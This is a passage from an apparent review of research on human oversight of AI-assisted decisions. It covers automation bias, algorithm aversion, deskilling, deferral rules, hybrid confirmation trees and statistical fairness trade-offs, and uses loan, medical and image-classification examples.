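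Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same table and would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. His reason is that recruiters lowered the better AI's accuracy from 85% to about 74%. Collins also quotes a popular account by Ethan Mollick in which recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI, but the estimates don't support that claim.

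Collins also objects that the study can't show whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or to the wording of the instructions. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Practice would have taught recruiters little about the difference, since in the eight practice cases with AI the better tool would make about one mistake on average and the weaker one about two. Collins expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy not to replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

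A later experiment supports Collins's suspicion that the figures alone matter little. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 94 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The same AI advised them throughout, but the researchers either said it was 95% accurate, said it was 70% accurate or gave no figure. People's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

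In a second experiment, Kokje and colleagues tested whether people miss things that rarely happen. They gave 78 people three blocks of 40 face pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. When such pairs were rare, participants were more inclined to answer "same person", but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against a problem with attention, because the 5% block contained only two pairs of different people. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare AI errors, since the AI was wrong three times in every block. Together, these experiments provide better evidence that people spend less time checking a good AI than that they miss more of its errors as a result.

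### Too little time or information to check

A reviewer may suspect an error but have no way to confirm it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests they may have done so because the recommendations seemed plausible, saved effort or were hard to verify. More time might help reviewers verify recommendations, but *Stuck on Suggestions* finds mixed evidence on time pressure, whose effects may depend on the task.

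Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether an explanation from the AI supplies the missing information. The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

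People working with the AI did better than either alone in every condition, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they often raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. This may be because the highlighting showed only the evidence for the AI's answer. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but they were less accurate overall than with the one-sided highlighting.

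Bansal and colleagues also explain why earlier research had made explanations look useful. Those experiments mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will improve their accuracy, whether or not it helps them recognise its mistakes.

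Explanations may work better when reviewers can check them against the evidence. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with advice from a language model. Their accuracy improved most when the advice included step-by-step reasoning, and they were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came as a list of possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more to compare with the scan than a list does.

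### Losing trust after seeing a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of how people react when they see a statistical model make mistakes. In the first, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked in their class. Most started with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the true result next to their own prediction, the model's or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own predictions or the model's on ten more students.

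Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it forecast more accurately than they did. In the group that saw both sets of results, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. In another task, people were also less likely to choose the model after seeing its results, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

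These participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, while a loan officer can decide on each file whether to follow the model. But if a few visible mistakes lower the officer's trust in all the model's outputs, the officer will also reject more of the correct ones.

### Too much confidence in one's own judgement

People can also reject a good model because they overrate themselves. In their second study, Dietvorst and colleagues showed all 206 participants both sets of results. They then paid some participants for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth and held the others to stricter standards. The easier target raised people's confidence in their own predictions (3.20 versus 2.67 out of 5) without significantly changing their confidence in the model. Fewer people chose the model under the easier target, even though they would still have earned more by choosing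 it.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters also overruled a tool that gave them correct answers. They rejected about 15% of its recommendations, even though the instructions described it as right more than 99% of the time. Experienced recruiters were more accurate than inexperienced ones without AI (73% against 70%) but less accurate with this tool (84% against 87%), though a gap this small could be chance. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, experience helped people resist wrong suggestions. Being willing to disagree with an AI is useful only when it makes mistakes the person can recognise.

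People's confidence is also an unreliable sign that they are right. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a test of a tool that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy.

### Losing the skill to check

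In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job while taking away their practice. Designers automate what they can and expect an operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires skill, which the operator loses by not doing the work.

A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), examined whether doctors find fewer growths without AI after they start using it. Four centres introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps, then used it for some colonoscopies and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma,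 a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is large enough to worry about, but it may not reflect lost skill. The patients in the two periods differed, and adjusting for the recorded differences may not have been enough. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may have been less attentive when they knew the AI wasn't helping, or they may have got used to looking where it pointed.

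A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
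| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors had neither gained nor lost skill once the AI was removed. The result for experienced doctors is reassuring but not decisive, because the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, though they studied only six doctors. Skill loss through AI is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

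### How one person can make both mistakes

Lowering reviewers' general trust in the AI, the apparent remedy for automation bias, leads them to overrule more right outputs as well as more wrong ones, so the spoiling rate rises along with the correction rate. Raising their trust, the apparent remedy for algorithm aversion, lowers both rates.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no loan decisions, and an officer overrules it whenever their doubt about a decision passes a limit. Doubt follows a bell curve, and its average is higher for wrong decisions than for right ones, by one standard deviation for a less discerning officer and two for a more discerning one. A suspicious officer's limit is one standard deviation above the average for right decisions, and a trusting officer's is two.

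| Officer | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less discerning, suspicious | 50% | 16% | 193 |
| Less discerning, trusting | 16% | 2% | 105 |
| More discerning, suspicious | 84% | 16% | 159 |
| More discerning, trusting | 50% | 2% | 70 |

The model alone makes 100 errors. The officer in the first row misses half of them and also overrules 143 correct decisions. Trusting the model more would help this officer, but even the ideal level of trust would reduce total errors only to about 99. A more discerning officer can reach 70. The main difficulty is therefore telling good advice from bad, which matters more than having the right level of trust.

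The experiments fit this account. The inexperienced radiologists misread about 80% of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and 20% when it was right. The explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested made people trust the AI more, but not better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

In the right conditions, people can judge well when to rely on an AI. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, had 132 online workers identify everyday objects in 256 distorted images. For 192 of the images, they had help from an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. People improved with all three, and came close to the score they would have had if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. The researchers suggest three reasons: people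 know how good they are at recognising objects, they had to rate their confidence, and they saw the right answer after every image. The experiment did not test these reasons separately.

### Answering before seeing the AI

If reviewers record their own answer first, the AI can't influence it. But they then have to work through every case in full, which may cancel out the time savings that justified using the AI. They may also stick to their first answer, as clinicians often did in the four unsuccessful studies.

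A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. This gives little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy from having people answer before they see the AI's answer. However, doing so also gives the organisation a useful record of what its staff know without the AI.

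### Planting test errors

Planting known errors among the real outputs, like the fictional threats shown to airport screeners, takes reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. A useful measurement also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people in the face-matching experiment adjusted their answers to how often mismatches occurred. Officers who expect planted errors may become more suspicious of everything, catching more errors but also overruling more correct decisions. An organisation should therefore measure both rates. Two recent trials with doctors in Pakistan, described below, used planted errors to measure reliance on AI, but did not test whether this keeps reviewers alert.

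### Training reviewers

People with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. Every physician had the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have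 done worse without it.

Training on a particular model's weak points is more promising in principle, because reviewers learn when to be suspicious. A bank might teach officers that its model makes mistakes about people with irregular incomes. It would first have to find out where the model fails, and then repeat the training whenever an update changed those weak points. The evidence is still thin. In the autism study, clinicians who had completed training differed from those who hadn't in how they responded to right and wrong suggestions, but the sample was small.

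### Showing how reliable each answer is

The most encouraging recent result comes from attaching a warning to each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

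Showing people a model's own certainty has helped less. It hardly changed individuals' average accuracy in the image experiment described earlier. In a third face-matching experiment, with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues displayed the AI's rating of how similar the two faces were. Accuracy improved slightly and people felt more certain, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. The similarity rating came from the same model that made the mistake, while the traffic light used the outputs of other models.

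The traffic light requires three extra model runs per case, and it can mislead if the other models share the first one's mistake. The trial probably understates that risk because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The other models had no particular reason to make the same errors, whereas language models may well share the errors they make naturally. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A hospital considering such a display should first test it on mistakes its own model has made.

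## Choosing which cases a person decides

A reviewer who checks every case spends most of their time on outputs that were already right, and can wrongly change any of them. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI, but those cases are hard to identify before anyone knows the right answer.

### Should the person or the AI delegate?

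In *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested this on 449 online workers in August 2018. The task and the AI model were the same as in the team's later advice experiment with 100 photographs. One group worked alone. Another could click a button to hand any image to the AI. These participants knew how accurate the AI was but did not see its answers. The AI's answers counted as their own and earned the same five cents when correct. The researchers used a third group's answers to calculate what would happen if the AI delegated images to people instead.

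| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can hand images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which passes uncertain images to people | 87.0% |

Letting people delegate images to the AI raised their accuracy slightly, but the gain could have been chance (p = 0.12), and they remained less accurate than the AI alone. Letting the AI pass images to people, which the researchers call inversion, raised accuracy ten percentage points above the AI's own. Choosing the right answer every time either the person or the AI had it would have given 89.9% accuracy. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), a manuscript the team later extended, reports the same four accuracy figures. The published article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), draws the same conclusions.

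Inversion uses the model's score for each class, which estimates how likely that class is to be right. If the top score is below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the image goes to a person. Otherwise, the AI's answer stands.

Average human accuracy isn't quite the best threshold, because people also do worse on the images the AI is less certain about. In the lines fitted to the 2019 data, an unaided person's accuracy is 0.44 + 0.31 × the AI's certainty, so the person and the AI are equally accurate at a certainty of about 0.64. The exact threshold made little difference, since every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%. The rule also worked with weak partners, since only three of the 146 people in the third group would have made the AI less accurate.

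However, everyone in the third group classified all 100 images, and the researchers later replaced their answers with the AI's on the images it would have kept. The 87% therefore shows the value of dividing the images this way, but not how people perform when they get only the difficult ones.

### Why people handed over the wrong images

Participants delegated harder images more often, but only among the 59 images that at least 70% of unaided people classified correctly. Among the other 41, difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated. For example, they delegated an image that only 20% of people could classify about as often as one that 60% could.

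In another experiment, with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Participants delegated the images they felt unsure about, which is evidence against algorithm aversion as the explanation. But on the harder images, their average certainty was not clearly related to the image's actual difficulty. The researchers conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know.

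Teaching people a rule for delegating helped a little. Participants who could delegate as they liked handed over 13% of the images and scored 74.8%. Those advised to delegate every image they rated below 4 handed over 34% and scored 76.7%. When the software delegated those images automatically, accuracy was 77.5%. Even with the rule enforced, people and AI together did no better than the AI alone, within the margin of error.

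Poor self-knowledge may not fully explain this. Participants who delegated freely were right on 43% of the images they kept and rated 1 for certainty, and on 87% of those they rated 4, so their certainty did track their accuracy. But images that people are unsure about tend to be hard for the AI too. If people in the automatic group were also right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those it received. The true figure was probably higher, because some people seem to have claimed certainty to avoid delegating. Still, the estimate suggests that people need to know both their own limits and whether the AI can do better on the same image.

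Outcome feedback didn't help either. In an experiment in the 2019 working paper, some participants saw the right answer after each of the first 50 images. On the next 50, those who had received this feedback and could delegate handed over 20% of the images and scored 77%. Those who had received no feedback handed over 19% and scored 76%. In a later test, in February 2021, people saw both the right answer and the AI's answer after every image, again with no clear effect. Feedback is therefore a less likely reason why people used AI help well in the study by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, although the task there was different.

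### How an algorithm learns when to defer

The threshold rule compares the AI with the average person, but people are better at some kinds of cases than others. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its decision on each of two loan applicants, one an employee and the other self-employed. Loan officers are right about 70% of similar employees and 90% of similar self-employed people. A rule based on the officers' average might let the model decide both cases, even though the self-employed applicant should go to an officer.

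In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed that a model should learn when to defer cases to a person by taking into account the particular person who will receive them. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a general method for training such models.

1. Collect past cases, each with its details x, the right answer y and the answer m that a person gave.
2. Set up a classifier h(x), which proposes an answer, and a rejection rule r(x), which equals 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when a person does.
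3. Adjust both to make the average loss over the past cases as small as possible, where

   loss = (1 − r(x)) × [h(x) is wrong] + r(x) × ([m is wrong] + k)

   Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The cost of a person's time, k, is measured as a fraction of the cost of an error.
4. For each new case, apply the rule before the person has answered. The ideal rule passes the case on when

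   P(person is right, given x) − k > P(classifier is right, given x)

With k at 0.05, the self-employed applicant's case goes to an officer because 0.90 − 0.05 is greater than 0.80. The model decides the employee's case because 0.70 − 0.05 is not.

Training the classifier and the rejection rule together, instead of adding a rule to a finished model, lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will decide, because its accuracy on the cases it passes to a person doesn't affect the team's results. It may then be less accurate by itself but more useful to the team, like the complementary model in Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment.

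The loss is hard to minimise directly, because a tiny change to the model usually doesn't change any decision, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "pass to a person" as one more possible answer, alongside "approve" and "refuse". On every training case, the model gets credit for the right answer, and also for passing the case on if the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the ideal rule. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed in 2022 that this method's estimates of the person's accuracy can be badly calibrated and even exceed 100%. They instead train a separate yes-or-no score for each option.

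To use such a method, a bank would need records of its officers' own decisions on many past applications with known outcomes. Those records would leave out refused applicants, whose outcomes are unknown. They would also show how officers decided when they handled every kind of application without the model, and officers may decide differently once the model handles the easy cases or they can see its estimates.

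### Allowing for how people respond

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise earlier work on deferral, which they call algorithmic triage, for ignoring these changes in behaviour. They propose measuring one thing: how often people are right when they see a calibrated AI estimate of a given size. If V(x) is people's accuracy when the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, the AI should decide whenever

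max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

The left side is the accuracy of simply following the AI. At x = 0.9, for example, following it gives 90%.

In a July 2024 experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 factual statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. When its estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and pass the rest to people.

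In September 2024 the researchers tested this policy against four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
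| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than that, and 2.6 points more accurate than giving people the AI's estimate on every statement. Showing people the estimate made no clear difference on the uncertain statements, so an organisation that used deferral in a setting like this could leave it out. If people had to decide every case, the organisation would want to keep the estimate, because it raised their accuracy by 3.5 points.

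The gain from deferral is much smaller than the ten-point gain in the image experiment, probably because these participants had less to add. A participant who called every statement true would have scored about 65%, not far below what people scored without AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people did badly when the AI was confident mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. They estimated that participants would have gained 1.7 points by giving their own information the right weight, but only 0.1 by correcting the weight they gave the AI. An earlier study of radiologists by some of the same researchers found the reverse, so the result may not carry over to professionals.

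The criticism of algorithmic triage also held up. For statements the AI rated as likely false, a forecast based on people's unaided accuracy would have been 61%. People who were shown a low estimate for these statements scored 73%, as the researchers' own method had predicted.

An update in August 2026 replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would pass only 14% of statements to people, down from about 45%, and its predicted accuracy is 86.7%, hardly better than full automation. If people decided every statement with the new model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are calculations that assume people would respond to a given estimate from Sol as they did in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's remaining errors by hand and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

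### Dividing a fixed amount of human time

Passing fewer cases to people frees some of their time, which the organisation can spend on the hardest cases. The 2025 paper by Fügener and colleagues builds this into a framework for allocating work, in which each case can go to the AI alone, to one or more people with the AI's advice, or to one or more people without it. The framework identifies the mix with the highest expected accuracy for a given amount of human work.

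The researchers applied the framework to the 100 images from the 2019 advice experiment, with enough human time for an average of one person per image. The AI decided the 64 images it was most certain about. One person with advice decided each of the next 16, and several people without advice decided each of the 20 hardest. If the framework used all the available time, about four people judged each of those 20 images. Withholding advice from these people preserves the variety in their answers.

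The gains below, from the paper's online appendix, are percentage points over having one unaided person classify each image.

| Data | AI on every image | Advised person on every image | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| People and AI good at different images | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| People and AI good at the same images | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| AI worse than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
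| AI much better than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

Dividing the images between people and the AI is clearly worthwhile when they are good at different ones (high between-task complementarity). When they are good at the same images, or the AI is much better overall, an organisation would do just as well by automating everything.

Advice contributed little. Of the 19.5 points, the researchers attribute 16.9 to substituting the AI for people, 3.0 to moving the freed people to other images, and −0.4 to advice. Advice contributed more, 6.1 of 18.6 points, in a subgroup of the data with high within-task complementarity, where people were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

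These results come from a simulation. The researchers used the same 100 images to estimate how accuracy varies with the AI's certainty and to measure the gains, so the gains on new images could be smaller. In the 2018 data, the simple threshold rule had already raised accuracy by about 15 points over people alone. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but most of the benefit seems to come from automating the right images and passing the rest to people.

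The framework also accounts for other work that staff could do. If that work is valuable, it makes sense to automate more cases, even some that a person would decide slightly more accurately. A bank might accept a few more errors on small loans so that its officers can spend the time on large ones.

### Routing by disagreement

All these methods depend on the AI's certainty, or on another estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that doesn't need such an estimate, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides. For yes-or-no decisions, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two answers differ.

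The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. If everyone's errors are independent, each person has accuracy h and the AI has accuracy p, it corrects h² of the AI's errors and spoils (1 − h)² of its right answers. Putting these rates into the condition for useful review gives

(h / (1 − h))² > p / (1 − p)

Two people who are each right 72% of the time correct 52% of the AI's errors and spoil 8% of its right answers. They improve on any AI that is less than about 87% accurate. If the AI is 77% accurate, final accuracy is 83%, three points higher than in the earlier example, where one such person took advice from the same AI. The second person would have to judge 38% of the cases. Real errors overlap, so the actual benefit will usually be smaller.

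Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

Advice with explanations from the AI rarely did as well as the tree. The tree was clearly better than 11 of the 16 versions the researchers examined, about equal to two and worse than three. Those three all came from the study of fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, where asking a second person was little better than tossing a coin.

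The tree's advantage comes from using the AI's right answers, and it is actually worse at catching the wrong ones.

| When the person and the AI first disagree | AI advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer follows it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People tend to keep their own answer when they see advice they disagree with, whether or not they are right. A second person has no earlier answer to defend. But when the AI is wrong, the case is often hard for people too, and the second person makes the same mistake about half the time.

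Over all cases, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so out of 100 cases the tree turns about eight fewer right AI answers into wrong decisions and leaves about three more AI errors uncorrected. Advice is better if leaving an AI error uncorrected does more than about three times as much harm as turning a right answer into a wrong decision. That could well be true for a hospital that uses AI to rule out cancer.

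The tree also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more human time. It needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while advice needed only one person per case. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of human time. The researchers also built the tree's results from recorded answers, so nobody in the study knew they were breaking a tie. Someone who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might take more care, or might try to guess which of them was the AI.

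An organisation can reduce the cost by choosing carefully who settles disagreements. People who were weak at a task gained about 17 points over AI advice when the second judge was a strong performer, but lost about one point when the second judge was also weak. A hospital could have junior doctors read every scan and call on a senior doctor only for disagreements.

The tree also ensures that at least one person independently reaches the final answer in every case, whereas deferral lets the model decide some cases alone. If a European bank lets its model reject applicants in clear cases, those rejections are solely automated decisions, and the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

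### Where routing fails

Deferral can't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. Suppose a bank's model decides 700 of 1,000 applications, leaves the other 300 to officers, and gets 98% of its own decisions right. It makes 14 errors that no officer sees. If the bank audits a random 5% of the automated decisions, or 35 files, it will find fewer than one of these errors on average, and it would have to check 500 files to find ten. Under the hybrid confirmation tree, a person looks at every case, but a confident error still gets through unless two people independently disagree with the AI.

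The model's certainty may also stop being a good guide when conditions change. Fügener and colleagues tested one such change in January 2021 by reducing the resolution of their images. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and people working alone scored 48%. Passing uncertain images to people still raised accuracy, to about 63% with the best threshold, and every threshold below 0.95 did better than the AI or people alone.

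This is encouraging, but blurring an image probably also lowers the model's certainty. In a recession, applicants' files might look the same as before while many more applicants default. The model's certainty would stay high, and it would keep deciding those cases itself. When certainty does fall, more cases go to people. A bank with enough officers to review 200 applications a day could suddenly have 400 in the queue. The extra work could tire the officers, and *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue among the things that affect how people and AI should share work.

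People's performance can change as well. Participants who could delegate images scored about 74% in 2018 but 53% in February 2021. The researchers link the drop to a fall in the quality of work across the same online marketplace during the pandemic. A deferral rule trained on the 2018 answers would have kept passing images to people who could no longer beat the AI on many of them. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring its staff's performance as well as its model's.

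There is little evidence about how people cope when they see only hard cases. In the inversion experiment and the datasets for the hybrid confirmation tree, people worked through an ordinary mix of easy and hard cases. Two of the policies in the fact-checking experiment gave people only the uncertain statements, and accuracy was within half a point of the predictions. But people judged only eight statements at a time and saw the right answer after each, so the experiment can't show how well they would do after months of such work.

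Over time, reviewers who no longer see ordinary cases may forget what one looks like and lose the skill they need to recognise an unusual one. They may also wrongly assume that the cases they see are typical. In the fact-checking experiment, 65% of all statements were true, but only 57% of those the AI passed on without its estimate were. The researchers told participants this, whereas loan officers might not know that the applicants they see default more often than applicants in general. But Fügener and colleagues suggest that people may find hard cases more interesting than routine ones, which could keep them attentive.

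A bank could send its officers some applications that the model would have decided itself, without telling them which ones. This would keep officers in practice with ordinary cases and could help the bank find errors in the model's high-confidence decisions, though it would take up some of the time that deferral saves.

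## Human oversight for fairness

An overall error rate doesn't show which people the errors affect. A bank could halve its wrong refusals and still turn away creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as those from another. Organisations often rely on a person to notice and correct this kind of gap. That person needs to know what "fair" means for the decision, and the common statistical definitions can conflict.

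### Why someone has to choose a definition

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Forty applicants in group A would default, as would 20 in group B. The bank can choose between two models. Both would refuse three-quarters of the future defaulters in each group, but they make different mistakes about people who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
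| **Model 1:** applicants refused | 40 | 20 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 10 | 5 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 17% | 6% |
| **Model 2:** applicants refused | 36 | 23 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 6 | 8 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 17% | 35% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 10% | 10% |

Under Model 1, refusals are equally likely to be correct in both groups, which statisticians call predictive parity. But a creditworthy applicant is far more likely to be refused in group A than in group B. Model 2 has error rate balance, which means that creditworthy applicants face the same risk of refusal in both groups, and so do applicants who would default. But its refusals are wrong about twice as often in group B as in group A.

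A better-designed model wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made no mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities. Let b be the share of a group that would default, v the share of refusals that are right, and n the share of defaulters the model misses. Then

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − n)

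If two groups have the same v and n but different b, their false positive rates have to differ. For Model 1, the equation gives a false positive rate of 0.67 × 0.33 × 0.75 = 17% in group A and 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.75 = 6% in group B.

This explains a well-known dispute about COMPAS, the reoffending tool from the *Loomis* case. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both findings can be correct because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates. In the data Chouldechova examined, from Broward County in Florida, the rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity could not also have equal error rates.

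Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who turn out to reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases nearly holds.

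The proof also applies to scores that people assign, so a loan officer faces the same conflict. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, and they can't get the answer from the data. This is a good reason to have people choose the fairness criterion before a system goes into use. It is a weaker reason to have an officer check every application, because officers with different ideas of fairness could treat similar applicants differently. The bank would also have to estimate most of the figures in the table because of selective labels.

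*A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) gives managers a decision tree for choosing a fairness criterion before developers build the model. The simplest option is "fairness through unawareness", leaving out legally protected characteristics such as gender or race. This often fails because other data can reveal them. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women", for example in the name of a club. The other options are to accept the same share of each group (demographic parity), the same share of the qualified people in each group (equality of opportunity), or to equalise acceptance rates among the unqualified as well (equality of odds).

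Morse and colleagues also want people to oversee the model after it is deployed, since a model that keeps learning can become unfair. They warn that managers may be overconfident or lose sight of the ethical side of a decision, which they call ethical fading.

### Four types of oversight

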